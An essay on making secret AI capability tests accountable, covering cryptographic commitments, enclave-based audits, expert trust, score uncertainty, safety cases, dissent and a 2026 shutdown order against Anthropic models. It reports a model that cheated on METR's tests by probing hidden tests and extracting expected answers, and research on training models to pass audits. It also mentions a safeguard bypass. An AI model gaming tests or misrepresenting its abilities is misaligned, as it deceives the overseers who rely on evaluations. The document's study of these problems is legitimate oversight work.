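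Publishing the procedure may not be enough. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the American lottery for immigrant visas. If officials published the lottery's computer code, outsiders could see that the code was fair, but it would produce different winners every time it ran, so an official could keep running it until a friend won. Kroll and colleagues propose that officials choose in advance a source of random numbers that no interested party controls, so that anyone can reproduce the draw.

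AI tests have the same weakness, because models usually choose words partly at random, so they may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. An institute that wanted a high score could run all 40 tasks five times and report the best run. To prevent this, the institute and the developer could each commit to a random number, reveal both, and use the sum to set the model's random choices. The institute would have to arrange this before the test, since it cannot backdate a commitment.

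### Secret surveillance orders

The most fully worked-out design for a public body concerns court orders that make technology companies give users' data to American investigators. Judges often seal these orders so that suspects don't find out, and then forget to unseal them. Suspects can't appeal orders they don't know about, and the companies have little incentive to appeal. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google alone received 27,850 requests in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts.

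Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith had proposed a public cover sheet for each order, with general details such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal. Frankle and colleagues designed a cryptographic version. When a judge signs an order, the court posts the seal's expiry date and a commitment to the order on a public ledger that participants can add to but not edit. The agency then posts a commitment to its request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order. The company does the same for the data it hands over.

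A Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 was accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. With this system, a forged order would have matched no judge's commitment, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof. An agency that fears revealing too much by pointing to a particular order can prove that its request matches one of the last 1,000 orders, without showing which one.

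Judges can also publish joint statistics, such as the total number of orders sent to Google. Each judge splits their figure into 12 shares and sends one to each regional appeals court, and the 12 courts calculate the total. Each judge's figure stays secret as long as at least one of those courts is honest and hasn't been hacked.

The team simulated this on one 16-core computer with random data. The appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges, slightly more than there are in the whole federal judiciary. When every judge took an equal part, the calculation took nearly eight minutes for 300 judges. Counting how many judges had exceeded some number of orders was much slower and could take tens of minutes. The zero-knowledge proofs were 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make. Simple ones took a few milliseconds to check,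 and the version that hides an order among 1,000 took about a third of a second. An institute with 48 hours could easily make proofs of this size.

The ledger can't reveal surveillance that an agency and a company agree not to record. Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone can't solve this. They rely on agencies and companies having reasons to report each other, and on judges checking the ledger when the data is used as evidence in court. An AI testing institute may be the only body that sees the marks, so fewer people could contradict it. The developer could provide some of this check by posting its own commitment to the model it submitted.

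MIT News described the system in 2018 as a proof of concept and reported that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges. The system's timings therefore show that computers can handle the computation, but not whether busy courts would reliably post their entries.

### The mutual privacy problem

The institute needs to protect its tasks, and the developer also has secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the mutual privacy problem. Let Pₘ and Pₑ be what the model's owner and the evaluator each want to hide, and Rₘ and Rₑ what each needs to know. If Pₘ ∩ Rₑ is not empty, the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. The problem is mutual if Pₑ ∩ Rₘ is not empty either, so that the owner also needs something the evaluator wants to hide.

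The developer wants to hide the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which are expensive to produce. It usually also hides the model's design and training data. The evaluator wants to hide its tasks and methods. The developer has no obvious need to read the tasks, but it may want to check that the evaluators are staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to do that is to watch what they type.

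Outside evaluators usually send their tasks to a model running on the developer's computers, so the developer could record them all. Some developers promise certain customers to keep no records, but Bucknall and colleagues note that an evaluator may have no way to verify this. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set rather than their fully private one.

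Letting developers see the tests can also be useful. After an early audit of one of its models by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information, which would preserve the evaluators' independence. This seems right for a test that decides whether a model may be released. A developer can still offer advice on method before the institute writes its tasks.

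Bucknall and colleagues also suggest using a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets. This requires no new technology, but both sides would have to agree on someone to trust. Enclaves and cryptographic proofs are meant to avoid the need for an intermediary.

### Proofs of test results

A developer could in principle prove its model's score without showing anyone the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes the kind of statement the developer would prove. The public part contains the model's design, the test text, a commitment to the weights and the claimed score. The private part, called the witness, contains the weights and all intermediate calculations. An auditor who checks the proof learns that the committed model gets the claimed score.

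This protects only the developer, because the test is public. Bucknall and colleagues make the same criticism of two earlier proposals for zero-knowledge audits, which assumed that the model's owner could see the whole audit.

These proofs also take far too much computation for large models. Proving that 40 marks add up to 26 takes little work, but proving that a model produced its answers means proving every calculation behind every word. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI models in use, says such proofs still require research and development. It found demonstrations on small models but no product from any of the four vendors it examined. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. It proposes enclaves instead, so that an applicant or an appeal board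 could check which model assessed a grant proposal.

### Attestable audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of such an enclave. The developer loads an encrypted model, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions and marking code. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result with a signed record containing hashes of the model, the questions and the code. Users can later talk to the model inside another enclave, which won't start if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the record. This closes one of the gaps in the 40-task scheme by letting people check that a developer tested the same model it released.

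They used Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion weights, and put 500 prompts to it from each of three standard tests.

| | Enclave prototype | Ordinary graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens, or word fragments, per second) | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much, mostly because Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. It cost slightly more than twice as much as the same kind of processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues think enclaves on graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about five times.

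At the prototype's speed, a 48-hour test would produce about 318,000 tokens, or roughly 8,000 for each of the 40 tasks. That is enough for short answers, but probably not for an AI agent trying to break into a network. The score was also lower, partly because the model had to be compressed to fit in the enclave. A drop of 7.5 percentage points on 40 tasks would turn 26 solutions into 23, so an institute that tested a compressed model might have to allow for the drop when it applied the threshold.

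### Pilots with companies' own models

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined ran a small enclave trial with Britain's AI institute and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset, so a failure of the protection would have done little harm to either side.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report a more serious trial in *Double Blind Evals*. They believe it is the first to protect one organisation's proprietary model and another's private test at the same time. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from a reserve that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, had never shown to any model. The prompts covered subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

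Each side has to approve the other's code before the enclave runs it, since a hidden program could copy the prompts and send them out. The code may also contain trade secrets, so Trask and colleagues allow each side to redact parts of it, provided the enclave verifies that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This is much better than blacking out text on a page, which gives the reader no assurance about what is hidden.

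The pilot did not fully achieve this. AVERI could not inspect all of the software that runs Gemini, because rewriting it to use only open components would have taken too much work, but AVERI accepted the arrangement anyway. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash.

A bigger weakness is that Google supplied the model in this pilot, owned the cloud and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is meant to protect users even if they distrust the cloud company, as long as that company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. AVERI still had more protection than a promise not to keep records would have given it, but it relied heavily on the company whose model it was testing. A test of Google's model on another company's cloud would be more convincing, if Google would agree to put the weights there.

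Trask and colleagues put the extra computing work at under 5%, a figure they take from Nvidia, which makes the graphics chip they used. Negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code took longer. An institute that might have to decide within 48 hours would need to finish both long before the model arrived. The pilot used a single chip, but the largest models need many, and Trask and colleagues leave multi-chip setups for future work.

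Enclaves weaken one argument developers make for limiting access, since evaluators can test a model without being able to copy it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators often need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They recommend using enclaves alongside confidentiality agreements and on-site work, because each covers different risks.

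### Passing the test without having the property

A proof can be mathematically sound and still mislead if the developer knew the test in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed this by designing training data that would make a model pass a particular audit. One model provably scored over 99% on the audit questions and under 30% on new questions of the same kind. Standard statistical checks for differences between the training and audit data did not detect the manipulation. Six of the nine published auditing schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

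A developer that had trained its model to fail the 40 tasks could likewise prove, quite truthfully, that the model solved only ten.

Luck and colleagues' remedy is test data that is independent of the model and its training data. The developer should commit to the final model before learning anything about the questions, and the auditor should draw new questions if the developer has learned much about the old ones. Writing new dangerous tasks for every model would be expensive, which is another reason to run tests in enclaves, where the developer never sees the tasks.

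### A correct proof about a bad rule

The main objection to all these tools is that they can show an institute followed its rule, but not that the rule was good. If the 40 tasks have little to do with real attacks, a proof that the model solved 26 of them is no reason to delay it. Worse, people may be so impressed by the mathematics that they stop asking about the tasks.

Kroll answers, in the summary of a talk also called *Accountable Algorithms*, that proofs supply evidence that courts, legislatures and the public need for their own oversight. Commitments would also stop a minister from quietly raising the threshold to 28 for a favoured company, or an institute from swapping a hard task for an easy one after seeing the answers. Critics could then focus on whether the rule was a good one instead of wondering which rule the institute had used.

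This reply is persuasive if the critics know enough about the rule to criticise it. Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, proposed using cryptography to hold courts accountable even when the law is classified. That is better than secret law with no checks, but someone who must obey a law they cannot read gains little from a proof that judges apply it consistently. A government could also use such a proof as an excuse not to publish rules that it could safely make public.

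The White House has not published its testing framework, for example. If officials had published a hash of the seven-page document on 31 July, a judge who later read the document could have checked that nobody had changed it since. Publishing the hash would have cost nothing and kept the contents secret, but a company could not have learned from it what "state of the art" meant.

Most people also cannot check a cryptographic proof themselves. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) compares such guarantees to the lock symbol in a web browser. People take the lock to mean that nobody else can read their messages. Strictly, it means that nobody else can read them without solving some very hard mathematical problems, having enormous computing power or being extraordinarily lucky. People rely on the lock without understanding this, partly because independent experts are free to look for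 flaws in it. A developer, journalist or campaign group can likewise ask any competent cryptographer to check a published proof about the 40 tasks, and the cryptographer won't need a security clearance or the institute's permission.

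## How non-specialists can challenge a specialist judgement

An outside cryptographer can confirm that the institute's marks add up to 26, but someone still has to decide whether a half-finished attack deserved a mark. A judge who can't follow the marking notes will probably defer to the institute, even if it wrongly credited three solutions.

Some deference to specialists is sensible, because a judge who overruled them based on her own reading of an attack log would probably make more mistakes than they do. But she can't easily tell which specialists deserve deference.

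### Judging the experts instead of the evidence

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. The novice can see how well each expert answers the other's objections, count the specialists on each side, and look at credentials, biases and track records.

Counting the specialists who agree helps less than it seems to. Suppose a judge is undecided about whether the three disputed solutions should count. A specialist who gets such questions right four times in five says they should, which makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour. If a second, equally reliable specialist works through the notes independently and agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If she trusts her colleague instead of checking, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Goldman holds that a second opinion adds support only if the second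 expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false.

He thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because some specialist claims later become easy to check. For example, a novice who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

Elizabeth Anderson, also a philosopher, offers a fuller set of criteria in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She ranks people by how close their training and research are to the question. She then looks for reasons to distrust them, such as a conflict of interest, past dishonesty, or a habit of repeating claims without answering the people who refuted them. Using climate change as her example, she argues that ordinary people with internet access could apply the criteria.

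Climate science is a fairly easy case, because thousands of researchers have published on it for decades. Few people test frontier models, and many of them have worked together, so they may not have reached their conclusions independently. If the minister delays a model, nobody finds out what it would have done, so the testers' track record doesn't grow. Secrecy also makes one of Anderson's warning signs, evading public refutation, unreliable. A tester who may not discuss the tasks can't reply to a refutation, so she will look evasive even if she has a good answer.

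The institute could also build a track record by having its staff predict, before each test, how many marks a second marker will change, and then publishing the predictions and results. After 20 tests, a judge who can't read an attack log could see whether the staff's confidence is usually justified. She would learn more about their marking than about their judgement of danger, but that's better than relying on their job titles.

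### Making experts answer to other experts and the public

Most people don't have time to vet specialists themselves. In *Public Deliberation and the Fact of Expertise* (2017), Cathrine Holst and Anders Molander accept that modern governments need experts and that laypeople can't directly verify what experts tell them. They propose institutions that would do much of the vetting. Their remedies include professional norms with consequences for breaking them, expert groups with varied members, and review by other specialists, officials, affected groups and the public.

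Norway's advisory commissions give non-specialists some ways to challenge specialist judgements. A commission may include academics, civil servants and representatives of interest groups, and members who disagree can publish a dissent in its report. The government usually puts the report out to public consultation before acting on it.

Alfred Moore's *Critical Elitism* (2017) argues that expert authority in a democracy depends on the public's ability to contest it. A citizen who sees rival specialists and campaign groups attack a finding without success has some reason to accept it, even if she can't follow the details. Laypeople can sometimes learn enough to join in. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists taught themselves how drug trials worked and persuaded researchers and officials to change them. But they had years to do it and could read about the trials.

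Reviewers from the same small field may share its blind spots, a problem the institute could reduce by including people from neighbouring fields. A security engineer who has never worked in AI could judge whether a half-finished attack on a practice network should count, and her career wouldn't depend on staying friendly with AI testers.

Secrecy is harder to get around. Critics' silence about the 40 tasks reassures the public only if enough of those critics could read the marking notes.

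### A court for scientific disputes

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as a science court, in which scientists would argue opposing sides of a question before scientific judges. The judges would rule on the facts and leave policy to politicians. Zeynep Pamuk revives the idea in *Politics and Expertise* (2021) but replaces the judges with a jury of citizens, who would also consider policy. She argues that cross-examination can bring out the value judgements and uncertain assumptions that scientists' conclusions often contain.

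In the 40-task case, a specialist for the developer could ask the institute how many of the 26 solutions were unfinished attacks. Jurors could notice if the institute's witness kept changing her answer, even if they didn't know how to attack a network.

Jurors might also prefer the more confident speaker. Giving each side one speaker can make a fringe view look as respectable as one that nearly every specialist holds, so jurors would need to hear how many specialists hold each view and why. Another problem is who chooses the question. In the late 1970s the governor of Minnesota proposed a science court on whether a high-voltage power line endangered health. The court never met, partly because farmers also wanted to contest whether anyone needed the line.

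Officials can't easily give a citizens' jury access to secret tasks within 48 hours. Opposing experts with security clearance could instead argue about the marking in a closed hearing. A citizens' jury would be more useful months earlier, when it could hear a public argument about whether 60% is the right threshold.

### What the model can do and how much risk is acceptable

A dispute about a threshold mixes a factual question with a value question. Specialists can help find out what a model can do, but they have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it. Standard risk management also separates the two questions, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Risk analysis estimates the likelihood and consequences of harm, while risk evaluation compares the result with criteria fixed beforehand to decide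 whether the risk is acceptable.

Let p be the probability that releasing a model leads to a serious attack, L the badness of that attack, and D the badness of delaying a harmless model. If the minister wants to minimise the expected loss, and a delay would prevent the attack, she should delay if

pL > (1 − p)D, or equivalently p > D / (D + L)

If the attack would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay, she should delay whenever the risk exceeds 1%. If it would be only nine times as bad, she should delay only when the risk exceeds 10%. The specialists' estimate of p may be the same in both cases. A citizen can argue about whether 99 or nine is closer to the truth without a security clearance or a computer science degree.

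The formula also treats everyone's losses as interchangeable. A delay mostly harms the developer and its customers. An attack on a power grid could kill hospital patients in another country, who had no say in the decision and would have gained little from an early release. Someone could accept every number in the calculation and still object that this is unfair.

Companies and governments have already made such choices. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's SB 53 treats more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as catastrophic. The definitions serve different purposes, and OpenAI says its safeguards also cover many smaller harms. But no experiment could show that a company should draw this line at thousands of deaths instead of 50.

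The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't keep values out of their factual work, because they have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a claim, and that depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and let others decide what to do. This is good advice, but a tester who must decide whether a half-finished attack counts may have to make a value judgement before there is a probability to report. She can at least publish the score under both rules, such as "26, or 23 if unfinished attacks do not count", so that readers can see the judgement and dispute it.

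### Checking a score of 26 out of 40

A challenger who knows only the score, the number of tasks and the threshold can still question the result. The model's success rate was 65%, but with only 40 tasks, luck could easily have moved it. One common formula for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, 0.65, n is the number of tasks, 40, and z is 1.96. The result is roughly 50% to 78%, which includes the 60% threshold. A model that solves exactly 60% of such tasks in the long run would score 26 or more out of 40 nearly a third of the time.

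Under the same formula, any score from 18 to 30 on a 40-task test gives an interval that includes 60%, so scores in that range don't establish whether the true rate is above the threshold. If the observed rate stayed at 65%, the institute would need about 370 tasks before the whole interval was above the threshold.

The calculation treats the 40 tasks as a random sample from a larger collection of relevant tasks. If the institute picked unusually easy ones, the true rate across the collection may be below the interval.

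It also assumes that the results are independent, meaning that, given the model's overall ability, its result on one task doesn't help predict its result on another. This may well be false. Suppose the tasks come in eight groups of five similar ones, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same group. The 40 tasks then provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 42% to 82%.

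The formula also assumes the marks are correct. It accounts for sampling error but not for wrongly credited solutions, poor tools, or tasks that have little to do with real danger, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The minister can reasonably reply that the model met the criterion in her published rule by solving at least 24 of these 40 tasks. The interval also extends to 78%, so it doesn't show that the model is safe. If she must be confident of the danger before delaying a model, 26 solutions are too few. If the developer must show that its model is below the threshold, even a score of 20 wouldn't be enough to allow release. Deciding who should get the benefit of the doubt is a value judgement, which she should have made publicly in her rule before the test.

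### How METR scored a model that cheated

METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) is a real example. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways.

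| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and its suite had few long tasks to begin with. In January, METR (2026) counted only 31 out of 228 that would take a person eight hours or more.

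METR said none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. A reader who has never seen one of METR's tasks can see why those readings are a reason to distrust the scale.

A non-specialist reader can also ask which scoring rule suits the decision. A company that wants to use the model for programming may reasonably count cheating as failure. A minister worried about cyberattacks may care a great deal that the model exploited the test environment, although this doesn't prove that it could complete a 270-hour task without cheating.

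METR nonetheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An outsider could fairly ask whether METR would have reached the same conclusion without OpenAI's scores.

OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this, said OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

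### Public claims and sealed evidence

A test score is one part of the argument for releasing a model. The whole argument is called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore includes a value judgement as well as technical claims.

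Other dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations after a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The developer in the 40-task case could publish all its claims and seal only part of the evidence.

| Public claim | Evidence to publish | Evidence to seal | A question that needs no secret content |
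|---|---|---|---|
| The model rarely completes dangerous tasks | Score, number of tasks and interval | Tasks and answers | Is the test large enough to support "rarely"? |
| Testers tried hard to bring out its full ability | Hours, tools and number of attempts | Methods that worked | Would a real attacker have more time? |
| Safeguards stop most misuse | Success rate of attempts to get past them | Working bypasses | Do the safeguards still work if someone steals the model? |
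| The remaining risk is acceptable | The full reasoning | Nothing | Who bears the risk, and did anyone ask them? |

Each sealed item of evidence could have a number, a cryptographic commitment, and a note from an outside reviewer who has read it. A critic could then point out, for example, that the third claim depends entirely on item 12 and ask what the reviewer thought of it. A critic can also challenge the reasoning. If every safeguard runs on the developer's own computers, the third claim does not cover a stolen copy of the model, however strong the sealed evidence is.

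A long, tidy safety case can still be wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left many hazards unresolved and not made this clear to its customer. Even without knowing much about fuel pipes, the customer could have asked how many hazards remained unresolved.

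Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that AI companies' claims are ready for this treatment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that their claims about keeping control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. External scientists would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the reasoning for themselves. They could also tell which evaluators were competent, which helps with the problem Goldman described.

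Her argument is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof. But a company that has to write down its claims may reveal how imprecise they are, which would help critics demand better ones.

### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines do not cover deployment, inside or outside the company.

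The proposal gives dissent a formal role. According to Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), another team member would write a report looking for flaws in the safety case and independently estimating the risk. The training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the training run. Auditors would get enough access to check the argument.

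This is better than letting the training team judge its own work. Dissents require a response, so managers can't simply file them, and a single worried leader can stop a run without persuading the others. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The company promises to publish its findings after serious incidents, but the safety cases would go to internal oversight bodies and auditors. Unless OpenAI also publishes the main claims and dissents, outsiders won't know what the leaders disagreed about.

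Zvi Mowshowitz would add vetoes for the board and some technical staff. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he calls the full version a good aspirational list but doubts that completing it would make a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says the company has introduced safety cases. It also says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A right to demand such a review would help a dissenter more than the possibility of one.

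Outside evaluators will see some of the material. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI agreed to give safety case documents to Transluce. Apollo Research has published the four claims it will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Anyone can now discuss whether these are the right claims, even though much of the evidence will stay inside the company.

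### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

Publishing a claim without its caveats can mislead people more than publishing nothing. On 1 October 2002, American intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. They released a public version three days later, and Congress voted to authorise a war within the following week. In July 2004, the Senate intelligence committee reported on how the two documents differed.

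The classified estimate warned that the agencies had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile, then gave its probable size. The public version kept an estimate of the size but dropped the warning. It also removed phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess" from several key statements, which made opinions read like facts. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

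The public version also left out important information about dissents. Most agencies thought that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, but the Energy Department thought the tubes were probably for something else. Readers of the public version could see that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but not who they were. The Energy Department employed many of the government's leading centrifuge experts, so readers applying Anderson's criteria would have given its dissent a lot of weight had they known its source.

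The Air Force, which knew a great deal about unmanned aircraft, did not accept that Iraq was developing them mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. The public version left out this dissent.

Secrecy could not justify all of these cuts. In July 2003, the government declassified much of the estimate's summary, including several dissents, and the words "we judge" had never revealed a source. If the cut text had been restored, the public would have known that the judgements were disputed and which experts to ask. That would not have made the estimate right. The committee found that the intelligence did not support most of the main judgements even in the classified version, and inspectors found no weapons stockpiles after the invasion.

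### Recording and publishing dissent

These failures suggest some rules for anyone who publishes the conclusions of a secret evaluation. A public summary should keep the classified text's expressions of doubt. Someone who dissented should confirm that the summary describes their view fairly, because the majority may not notice what it has left out. If security requires a change in wording, the summary should say so.

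The institute should also publish the number of dissenters and their relevant expertise. It can withhold their names if they might face threats or retaliation. The public learned of such a split over the H5N1 papers, but a count is more informative if readers also know whether the minority included the only virologist or the only lawyer.

Dissenters should write down their objections before the decision, in their own words. They should say whether they dispute the facts, the marking rule or the amount of risk the minister is willing to accept. The institute could publish a cryptographic commitment to each dissent on the same day, so that nobody can later soften a dissent or invent one to avoid blame.

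Someone must then reply to the challenge. In DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* report, two employees say they warned executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees say no new security measures followed. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. Under a stricter rule, the executives would have had to explain why the existing monitoring was good enough, and an oversight body would have received both the warning and the reply.

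People also need protection to disagree openly. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and they believe it was for safety advocacy, Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence. An independent person with access to the files should therefore review the dismissal of anyone whose dissent is on record before it takes effect. Meanwhile, the employer can suspend the dissenter's access to secrets if there is a real danger of a leak.

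Publishing dissent can help people who want to discredit sound science. A company could encourage one friendly expert to object to every delay. This danger is one reason advisers may prefer to present an agreed position, as Britain's pandemic advisers did. But John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that demanding unanimity pressures experts to hide their disagreements. They would have more confidence in a group whose minority says it received a fair hearing and accepts that the majority's view should stand as the group's position.

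The institute can discourage empty objections by requiring dissenters to identify the evidence or assumption they reject. In the 40-task case, its public notice might read: "One of three markers, a specialist in network attacks, counted 23 solutions instead of 26 because three attacks stopped before the final stage." That sentence would be of almost no use to an attacker, but the developer would learn from it that the delay depends on whether an unfinished attack counts, and could ask a judge to have someone else re-mark those three answers.

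## Urgent decisions with review afterwards

A specialist might need several days to re-mark three disputed answers, but the minister in the 40-task case has only 48 hours. If she can't wait, she can issue a provisional order, which takes effect at once and lapses unless she justifies it on review by a set date. If she is wrong, the developer loses some time, but somebody has to check her reasons before it loses much more. In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models offline with an order that took effect at once and set no review date.

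### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank.

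On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restriction, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

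Officials had acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts, which differ on how serious the finding was and what happened before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company refused. He claimed the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work, and described the order as a reluctant last resort.

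Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the vulnerabilities the bypass exposed were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could do the same, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) cites a report from a single source that suggests another possible motive, which is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

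If Anthropic's comparison is correct, it is a strong argument, because switching off one model does little to stop attackers who can get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself. The government could have answered with its own results, or at least said which danger it had in mind.

Four House members, two from each party, asked for this information on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), contained twelve questions, including what evidence supported the order, when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and what it would take to lift the restrictions. They requested a reply by 26 June and offered to attend a classified session if necessary.

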